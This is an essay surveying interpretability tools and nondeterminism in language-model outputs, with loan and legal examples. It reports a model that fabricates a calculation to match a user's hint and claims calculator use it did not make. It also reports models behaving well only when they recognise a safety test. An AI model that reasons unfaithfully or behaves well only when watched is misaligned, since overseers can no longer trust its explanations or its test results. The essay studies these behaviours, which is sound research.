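Another test of the table feature used text that does not look like arithmetic. The feature is active in citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model can work out the year of volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to produce exactly the last digit the graph predicts.

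### Working backwards from a hint

In another case, the model has to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user says they worked it out by hand and got 4. The model's chain of thought gives the cosine as 0.8, which leads to the user's answer. If the angle is in radians, the cosine is actually about 0.755, so a reader could take 0.8 for the rounded result of a real calculation.

The graph shows the model working backwards from the suggested answer, 4. Features for 4 combine with features for the upcoming multiplication by 5 to produce 4/5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved the model's response away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model consistently produced a chain of thought that ended at the new answer.

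The researchers compared this with a problem the model can solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph for that problem shows the model finding the square root of 64. The model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. In a third version, which asked for the cosine without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the researchers could not rule out that their method had missed one.

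Changing the hint would have been enough to show that the answer depends on it, as in the hint tests on reasoning models. The graph also shows how the hint entered the reasoning. The chain of thought presents 0.8 as a step towards the conclusion, but the model had derived it from the conclusion. A tester who only checked whether the explanation mentioned the hint would have missed this.

### How much an approximate model can show

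The graph describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude. To address this, the researchers intervened in the original model. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

Lindsey and colleagues point out limits to this reply. Their technique holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects inside the network are guaranteed to agree with the graph. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output. Some interventions also had to be unnaturally strong. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, they had to raise the synonym features to six times their normal activation.

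The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. It also doesn't show why the model attends to some parts of the text over others, so the researchers cannot explain why the model attended to the user's answer in the cosine case.

The presence of a step in a graph is therefore better evidence than its absence. In the cosine case, suppressing or changing the hint changed the number that the model presented as calculated, which is enough to show that the number depended on the hint. The claim that the model did not carry the 1 relies on the absence of that step from the graph, but the step could be hidden in the error terms or the attention patterns. An auditor who finds no trace of ethnic origin in the graph of a loan refusal has even weaker evidence that ethnic origin did not affect the decision.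 The researchers say that failing to find a problem would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often explain a behaviour by a circuit, a part of the network that produces the same outputs when run on its own. A further objection, which would apply even to a perfect copy of the network, is that there may be many such circuits. *The Dead Salmons* gives a minimal example, restated here for loans. A model stores the applicant's district twice, in A and in B, and refuses the loan if either value is 1. The table compares the full model with three proposed circuits.

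| | Poor district | Other district | Other district, A set to 1 | Other district, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Circuit with A only | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |
| Circuit with B only | refuse | approve | approve | refuse |
| Circuit with A and B | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |

On ordinary files, all three circuits match the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Ablating only A or only B changes no decision, just as single edits changed nothing in the stricter lending model. After setting each value to 1 for applicants from elsewhere, only the circuit with both A and B still matches the model.

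In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations in networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search. One network with two hidden layers of three units had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as 535.8 different arrangements of logic gates.

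They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that behaved like them. They replaced each place's activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So passing a strict intervention test does not prove that an algorithm is the only one that fits.

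Tiny networks with one simple task may exaggerate the problem. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. But the number rose steeply with network size, and a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but think someone would have to show this.

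They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it allows people to predict and control the model. How well this reply works depends on the kind of reason given. "Your debts are too high" implies only that the debts affected the decision, which a tester can check without knowing the circuit. "I carried the 1" describes a particular procedure, so a rival procedure that fits the evidence equally well is a serious problem. More varied interventions can rule out rivals, as in the table, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the procedures.

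### Structure in random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

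Networks with random weights can produce the same kind of result. Earlier researchers had found seemingly meaningful features in random language models, and others had matched algorithms to random networks using interventions. *The Dead Salmons* therefore proposes a control similar to the randomised-weight checks for saliency maps. One applies the same method to many randomised copies of the network and counts how often the result is at least as good as in the real one. If this happens in *k* of *B* copies, the p-value is

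p = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

If three of 100 random copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained network.

The study applied this control to probes, with 100 random copies for each task. At every layer of BERT, the older language model that Filippova and Ebert also used, probes told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, so a probe can learn which words go with which label. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

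The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model, Pythia-160m. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, and only their later layers were random. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. The trained layers had added some geographical structure, but far less than a comparison with guessing alone would have suggested.

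Researchers choosing a control therefore have to decide what they want to rule out. *The Dead Salmons* also asks them to report how much their explanations vary between datasets and settings, and which rival explanations remain. The random-network test is a minimal check. The model with two copies of the district would pass it, but the test would not show which circuit is right.

### Representations a model can put into words

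*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the process that generates their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. The addition case fits this view. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) offers contrary evidence from models trained to predict how they would behave if their input were different. The models' behaviour drifted from the fixed training examples, yet their self-descriptions matched the new behaviour better than they matched those examples. This suggests some privileged access, but the evidence is behavioural and does not identify what inside the model connects its self-descriptions to its behaviour.

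*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026, looks for such a connection in the activations of Claude models. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later in the text. Let *h*ₗ be the vector at layer *l* for a token at position *t*. The lens first calculates how a small change in this vector affects the final-layer vectors at *t* and all later positions *t*′, and averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

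*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*).

Multiplying an activation by *J*ₗ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to express, whatever role they play in a particular prompt. The researchers call activations built from a small number of these word directions the J-space.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These readings call for the same caution as probes, and the researchers also ran interventions.

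One intervention swaps two concepts by exchanging the activation's components along their word directions and leaving the rest unchanged. Anthropic's summary reports that J-space patterns causally affect performance on tasks with several steps. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers suppressed the entire J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning. This result is weaker evidence than a swap, because damage to almost any part of a network may affect hard tasks first.

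In some safety evaluations, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had not before. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, a reason its answer might not mention. An auditor could also use the lens on a loan file. If a word for an ethnic group appeared while the model read the postcode, she could suppress that representation and see whether the refusal changed. Other researchers have made similar internal edits to reduce bias in hiring decisions.

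A training experiment by Gurnee and colleagues provides the most direct evidence of a link between what models say and what they do. They trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space, and removing them largely reversed the improvement. So representations that a model uses to talk about its principles can also influence its actions. But the researchers had trained the model to make those statements, and the result does not show that its ordinary explanations are accurate.

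Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, and an explanation that relies on the J-space could easily miss their influence. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, apart from some extensions, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. The Anthropic report was still changing at the time, partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is closer to a review than to an independent replication.

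## Why the same question gets different answers, 2024–2026

Tests that edit a model's input or its activations compare two outputs and attribute the difference to the edit. But language models often give different answers to exactly the same text, so the output might have changed anyway. Some of this variation is deliberate, because at any temperature above zero a program picks each token partly at random. Even at zero, small differences in the arithmetic can change which token it picks. A provider may also replace a model without changing its name, and some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. These causes are separate from rewording the question, which can also change the answer.

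### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains the consequences using a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this format can only store it as 1250.

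Because the computer rounds after every addition, the result can depend on the order:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

In the first calculation, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of 10²⁰, so it is lost. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. Thinking Machines Lab also added the same eight numbers, whose exact sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

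A language model computes its token scores from a very large number of such sums, so adding in a different order can change the scores slightly. But this doesn't explain why the order would change between two runs of the same request.

### How other users' requests change the order

The usual explanation was concurrency. A graphics processor, or GPU, runs many calculations at once on separate cores. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions varies from run to run.

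Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU 1,000 times and got identical results every time, although the GPU was both rounding and working in parallel. The company argued that rounding and parallel work alone therefore don't explain why a language model's answers vary. In some GPU programs, cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, but this hardly ever happens in the programs that compute a model's token scores. A server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice will produce the same outputs.

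To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the set of requests varies. In a large batch, each core can calculate a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the program may split one sum among several cores and then add their partial totals.

Suppose a computer adds 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4, which is exactly 1012, but rounds each result to three significant digits. A core working alone adds 4 to 1000 and gets 1004, which rounds back to 1000, and the same happens with the other two fours. If two cores share the work, one gets 1000 from 1000 + 4, but the other gets 8 from 4 + 4. Adding these gives 1008, which rounds to 1010.

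A calculation is batch-invariant if a request gives the same numerical result whatever other requests the server processes with it. Common GPU programs are not batch-invariant. In one demonstration, multiplying a row of numbers on its own gave a different result from multiplying it together with 2,047 other rows. Other users' traffic affects the batch size, which affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers, but their text does not leak into the answer.

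So the older account was right about rounding but wrong about what makes the order of addition unpredictable. Programs that always add in the same order would help, but moving to a different type of processor would not, because the load on those servers varies too. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, had already heard from insiders that providers mix data from different jobs to save computing resources, and they expected the problem to last for that reason.

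### One prompt, 1,000 runs

To measure this effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match word for word less than 8% of the time.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After a split like this, the model is continuing two different texts, so its probabilities for the next tokens can differ by far more than a rounding error. The 992 Queens answers must have split again later, since no single answer appeared more than 78 times.

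The company then replaced the relevant GPU programs, called kernels, with batch-invariant versions. All 1,000 answers were now the same.

Making the outputs deterministic slowed the software down. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, another program for running language models, although on different workloads. In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while its deterministic mode always produced one. LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

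SGLang can also make sampling repeatable at temperatures above zero. The user supplies a seed, a number from which the program generates its random choices, and the same input and seed then give the same tokens. A tester who resamples a model's reasoning 100 times could therefore let someone else reproduce every run.

The other person would need the same setup, because a different GPU or software version can still change the numbers. Most users also cannot choose the kernels, because they use models through a company's servers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) says that such services do not guarantee identical outputs, and quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

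Batch invariance makes a close decision repeatable, but a trivial change to the applicant's file could still reverse it.

### When the answer changes and not just the wording

Queens is part of New York City, so the Feynman answers still agreed about his birthplace after their first split. For a loan decision or an exam question, the outcome matters more than the wording. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) measured how much both varied. Five models were run through commercial services on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed.

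Their first measure, TARr@N, is the percentage of questions for which all N runs produce exactly the same text. TARa@N is the percentage for which a program extracts the same answer from all N runs, correct or not. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as agreement for TARa but not for TARr. The table shows GPT-4o's results on five of the tasks when the prompt included a few worked examples.

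| Task | Same text in all ten runs (TARr@10) | Same answer in all ten runs (TARa@10) | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a path returns to its start | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Humorous edits of film and band names | 0.0% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 81.5% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
| College mathematics | 0.0% | 50.0% | 69.0% |

On half of the college mathematics questions, GPT-4o changed its answer at least once in ten runs. A tester who edited one fact in such questions and compared one run of each version would see some answers change even if the fact had no influence. There is a separate dispute over whether a legal answer or an exam grade that varies like this can count as a judgment.

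These rates depend heavily on the number of runs. If a model gives its usual answer to each question 95% of the time, all ten runs agree on only about 60% of questions (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), while two runs agree on about 90%. A TARa@10 of 50% therefore does not mean that half of the answers are guesses, and a TARa figure from ten runs cannot be compared with one from two.

Accuracy varied less than individual answers, because some changes corrected errors and others introduced them. Even so, the best and worst of ten identical runs differed by up to 15 percentage points, enough to change the order of models in a ranking based on single runs. Atil and colleagues also report a 72-point gap for the model Mixtral on college mathematics. This gap is between a best case of 75%, which counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and a worst case of 3%, which requires all ten runs to be right.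 They mistakenly describe it as a difference between runs. The median run scored 31.5%, and since runs differed by at most 15 points, none came near either figure.

Longer answers tended to be less stable. When the researchers ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, the outputs were identical, which fits the batching explanation. They could not inspect the commercial servers, so they could only speculate about the cause there. The experiments date from February 2025 and used models that were already fairly old, so the rates may be different for current models.

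### Which tokens are most affected

Comparing finished texts reveals a difference in a model's probabilities only if it changed a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues measured the probabilities themselves in *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026). They ran questions 50 times alongside other questions, in batches of 2 to 16, and recorded how far each token's probability moved. They stopped the comparison where the texts first diverged, so that the text before each compared token was the same.

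About 90% of the token probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as five points. The probabilities that varied most were between about 0.2 and 0.8.

The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, explains this. If only two tokens are possible and *d* is the difference between their scores, the first has the probability

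*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

A small change δ in *d* changes *p* by approximately *p*(1 − *p*)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 changes by 2.5 percentage points, one of 0.8 by 1.6 and one of 0.99 by 0.1. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the scores varied by about the same amount whether the probability was high, low or in between.

The variation was similar across models from four companies, four types of GPU, and versions of one model with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. It increased with batch size. Fu and colleagues infer that some models give less stable answers because they more often assign nearly equal probabilities to the top tokens or because they write more. The second explanation fits the earlier experiments, in which longer answers were less stable. If Fu and colleagues are right, a tester could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how likely an answer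 is to change.

At temperature zero, however, a token's probability can change without changing the output. A token with a probability of 0.8 will still be chosen after a shift of two percentage points, because no other token can have more than about 0.2. A shift that small can change the choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied.

Fu and colleagues expect these shifts to noticeably affect the text at temperatures above zero, but did not measure the effect on complete answers. For a single decision, the effect should be small compared with that of deliberate sampling. Moving the probability of approval from 0.45 to 0.47 changes about two decisions in 100, whereas two samples from the original model already disagree about half the time.

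### Ignored settings and silent updates

A tester may also think sampling is off when it isn't. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models graduate economics problems five times each, always requesting a temperature of zero. The requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards them to companies that host the models.

OpenAI's reasoning models do not support a temperature setting. A request that includes one produces an error if sent directly to OpenAI. Through OpenRouter, the same request succeeds, but the model uses its own default. In June 2026, Akimitsu requested a temperature of 1.5 from GPT-5.5 through OpenRouter and got an ordinary answer with no warning. According to DeepSeek's documentation, setting a temperature for its reasoning model R1 causes no error but has no effect. Two runs of R1 at a requested temperature of zero reached the same answer by different derivations,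 and their reasoning differed in length by about 13%. In a pilot, R1's final answer varied in about one in five sets of repeated runs.

These checks show that the services accept the setting, but they do not alone show that the services ignore it. A model could well give an ordinary answer at 1.5, and batch effects alone could make two derivations differ at zero. Documentation is better evidence. Where there is none, a tester can run one prompt many times at the lowest and highest permitted settings. If the answers vary equally at both, the setting probably does nothing.

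Akimitsu's measure of consistency therefore means different things for different models. A changed answer at zero points to something like the batch effect if the model applies the setting, but may be ordinary sampling if the model doesn't apply it.

Updates are harder to notice because the answers may be stable on any one day. Akimitsu cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered under unchanged names. In one case, accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Answers can also vary because a service such as OpenRouter can send successive requests to different hosts, which may store the model's weights with different precision.

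If a tester runs all the original loan files in March and all the edited ones in June, a model update in between will look like an effect of the edit. She can avoid this by alternating original and edited files within a short period, as Pfungst alternated his two kinds of trial with Hans. Running each file 100 times would not help, because the extra runs would only measure the difference between the old and new models more precisely.

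### What temperature zero does to an estimate

Even a service that obeys the setting perfectly can give a tester misleading results at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce random variation in scores. A model's average score on a test is uncertain for two reasons: the test contains only some of the possible questions, and the model may answer each one differently on another run. If *x* is the probability of a correct answer to a question, *n* the number of questions and K the number of runs per question, the variance of the average score is

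[Var(*x*) + E(*x*(1 − *x*))/K] / *n*.

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second is the average variance between runs of the same question. Running each question more times shrinks only the second term.

Miller gives two examples with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. In the first, the values of *x* at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every *x* above 0.5 becomes 1 and every *x* below it becomes 0. In the second, the values at a temperature of 1 are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. The table gives the mean score and the variance before division by *n*. The single-run figures follow from the formula.

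| | *x* from 0 to 1 | *x* from 1/3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score at temperature 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Mean score at temperature 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Variance at temperature 1, one run per question | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| Variance at temperature 1, unlimited runs | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Variance at temperature 0, any number of runs | 0.250 | 0.188 |

Miller's results are correct, except that his second example prints 1/4 instead of 3/4 for the share of questions that the model gets right at temperature zero. In his first example, the lowest variance that repeated runs can achieve triples at temperature zero, from 1/12 to 1/4. With only one run per question, the variance is 1/4 at either temperature, and in the second example it even falls slightly at zero. But at temperature zero, more runs can no longer improve the estimate. Didenko and colleagues merge the two examples into one, which makes it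 seem that a single change of temperature both triples the variance and raises the mean from 2/3 to 3/4.

The shift in the mean is a bias only if the tester wants to know how the model behaves at a temperature of 1. If a lender runs its model at zero, a test at zero measures the right thing, and Miller makes an exception for this case. But many users get sampled answers, and a score at zero may be too high for them. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2025) found that always taking the most probable token generally outperformed sampling on most of the tasks it tested. Comparisons between models may be less affected. Didenko and colleagues found that models kept roughly the same order on a test of cultural values when the temperature changed.

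Temperature zero can badly distort comparisons between the two versions of a loan file, because it hides any change in approval probability that doesn't cross 0.5 and exaggerates any that does. If the probability is 0.55 with one postcode and 0.45 with another, the measured gap is 100 percentage points instead of 10.

When a service provides token probabilities and the model answers in one token, Miller recommends using the probabilities directly, which removes the variation between runs. Otherwise, he recommends leaving the temperature unchanged, running each question several times and averaging the results for each question before calculating the uncertainty. In his first example, two runs per question reduce the variance by a third and six runs by five-ninths, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

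A chain of thought makes temperature zero even less predictable, because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always lead to the most probable decision. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning about a loan in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first opening always ends in refusal, and the other two always end in approval. The model approves the loan 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, but always refuses it at temperature zero because it always takes the first opening.

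## Whether an answer that varies can count as a judgment, 2025–2026

If a model approves a loan application in 60% of runs, the applicant's result depends partly on which run the lender uses. Lawyers and computer scientists have defended versions of three views: that the model has not judged her application at all, that its judgment is the 60% approval rate, and that the lender only needs to make the output reproducible. The dispute matters more when the decision itself often changes, and not just its wording.

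### Five hundred cases that divided judges

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) drew its questions from 500 decisions of the US federal courts of appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognise the case. Three models then answered each question 20 times at temperature zero, choosing which party should win. A model counted as unstable on a question if it did not choose the same party every time.

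Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature OpenAI fixes at 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14. They interpret a p-value of 0.04 as a 96% probability that o1 is more stable than GPT-4o. A p-value does not measure that probability, though the difference is suggestive.

Occasional reversals can add up to a high instability rate, as with the ten-run rates that Atil and colleagues measured. A model that chose the same party 97% of the time on every question would be unstable on about 46% of them over twenty runs. GPT-4o and Gemini did have disproportionately many questions on which nearly all runs agreed. Twenty identical answers do not prove stability, because they are compatible with a probability of up to about 14% for the other answer.

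The instability depended more on the model than on the question. All three models were unstable on the same 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. In a case about commercial speech, the law allowed a restriction only if it went no further than necessary. The models found that the restriction met this standard when they upheld it, and that it did not when they decided for the other side.

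Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also report that GPT-4o and Claude agreed with the actual court slightly more often than chance, at 53.9% and 52.9%, and Gemini less often, at 46.4%. They give a margin of error of about one percentage point, which they get by treating the 10,000 answers from each model as independent. But there were only 500 different questions, so the margin should be about four points, and none of the three models clearly differs from chance.

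### How often two runs disagree

If a model approves a case with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The majority of five runs approves with probability

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵.

| Probability of approval | Two runs disagree | Majority of five approves | Two majorities of five disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 68% | 43% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 90% | 19% |
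| 0.924 | 14% | 99.6% | 0.8% |

Voting works well when the model strongly favors one answer. At 0.924, a single run seems fairly dependable, but two runs still disagree in one case out of seven. A majority vote of five runs almost eliminates the disagreement. At 0.6, five runs hardly help. Even a majority vote of 25 runs approves only 85% of the time, so two such votes would disagree in about a quarter of cases. Voting is therefore least effective for the applicants whose result depends most on chance.

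Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, studied a different kind of decision, whether to comply with a harmful request. He gave 876 such requests to four small open models, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the result from many runs 92.5% of the time. Two runs would disagree about 14% of the time if every request were equally likely to match, but the true figure must be lower because the disagreements were concentrated in a minority of requests. Nearly 90% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. At temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of the requests got different labels across five runs, depending on the model. Some of these changes came from the separate model that labelled the answers.

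### Graders that disagree with themselves

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models to grade the answers of other models. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models grade answers from a company's chatbot ten times each, scoring relevance, accuracy and completeness from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still varied, most of all for completeness. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made the GPT models more consistent but made little difference to the Claude models. The variation in Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell to about zero. Lau could not release the company's data, so nobody else can check the results.

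Gemini graded consistently but still disagreed with the other models. When a chatbot explained why it could not provide a diagram, Gemini gave the answer full marks for completeness because it justified the limitation, while GPT-4o gave it half marks because it suggested no alternative. Getting the same score again from either model would not show which standard the company should use.

The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest, and the results for newer ones come from other tasks. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports five runs of 70 prompts. The probability that two runs of the same prompt gave different labels was zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 4.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 8.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 10.3% for GPT-6 Luna. Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 prompts and the passage it cited as grounds on 23. *Securing AI-Generated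 Code* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave its most common verdict on the security of computer code in about 83% of runs.

A more capable model is not necessarily more consistent. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The study did not establish whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers vary more than the earlier three runs had shown.

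A model's verdict is also less repeatable when the things it compares differ only slightly. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran leaderboard-style claims, in which a model judges which of two others answers better. Three Claude models and a Gemini model confirmed in at least nine of ten runs that Claude Opus 4.5 beats the smaller Haiku 4.5 on the Arena-Hard benchmark. When they compared Opus 4.5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.1, the Gemini judge favoured the newer model every time, but the Claude judges did so in only four or five runs. A majority vote might be a remedy, but *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which examines the same benchmark, lists this as something researchers still need to test.

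### An unstable verdict as no judgment

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The comparison assumes that a verdict should follow from the case. If the same text leads to opposite verdicts, nothing in the case can explain why a party lost in one run and not in another. Such verdicts also violate the principle that courts should treat like cases alike, since the cases are identical.

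The law article *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises the use of models to interpret legal texts. Critics point to a "reliability gap", meaning that models do not always give consistent, reproducible answers, and an "epistemic gap", meaning that even a consistent answer may not measure what people take a text to mean.

But the models' answers, unlike a coin toss, depended on the case. Claude chose the same party in all 20 runs on 447 of the 500 questions. A fair coin would land the same way 20 times in a row about once in 500,000 attempts. The comparison with Shull fits only the questions on which a model is close to evenly split. Anyone who holds that an unstable verdict is not a judgment has to say how much instability is too much, because a rule that allowed none would disqualify a model that reversed itself once in a million runs.

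I think the expert's review supports the critics on one point, although it might also seem to excuse the models, since a hard case may allow two reasonable answers. If both analyses are sound, neither explains why the model reached that verdict and not the opposite one. A party who reads that a restriction went further than necessary has a legal reason for the result, but another run of the same model might have produced the opposite conclusion.

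Human judges disagreed about these cases too, which is why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose them. But disagreement between judges does not show how often one judge would reverse herself if she decided the same case 20 times with no memory of the earlier decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether the models are less stable than people.

### The judgment as a distribution

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, reject the demand for a single fixed answer because, in their view, reducing many possible outputs to one hides what the model is uncertain about. They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism requires exactly the same output every time. Distributional reproducibility requires only that each kind of output keep the same frequency, and semantic stability requires that the meaning or the practical result stay the same. On this view, a model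 that approves an application in 60% of runs this week and 60% next week is reproducible in the way that matters.

The distribution contains information that a single verdict lacks. A lender who knows that one application has an approval probability of 0.6 and another 0.99 can send the first to a loan officer. Joshi and colleagues add that dangerous outputs may be rare, so a tester who looks at one output per prompt will underestimate the risk.

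The argument is especially natural when the question is about a population. American judges often look for the ordinary meaning of a legal text, which is how ordinary speakers would understand it. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, asked GPT-3.5 whether things such as buses, bicycles and skateboards are vehicles. They ran each prompt 100 times because they considered the distribution of replies better evidence than the single most probable reply. If 70% of people call something a vehicle, a tool that always outputs "yes" leaves out the other 30%.

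In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier by pointing a gun at him. While working on the case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked Claude twice what the phrase ordinarily means and got slightly different answers. This worried him at first, but he came to accept some variation because it resembled the way people vary their speech. By his own account, the two answers had practically the same substance, so his reasoning does not cover a model that says yes in one run and no in the next.

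Researchers can test whether a model's distribution of answers resembles a human one by comparing responses to the same questions. Kruse (2026) had GPT-4o play the 2,835 participants in an earlier survey about vehicles, using realistic demographic profiles. The model's distribution of answers did not differ significantly from the human one (p = 0.915), but this does not show that the two distributions match. The prompt also varied with the profile, so the result does not show that repeating one prompt produces a human-like spread.

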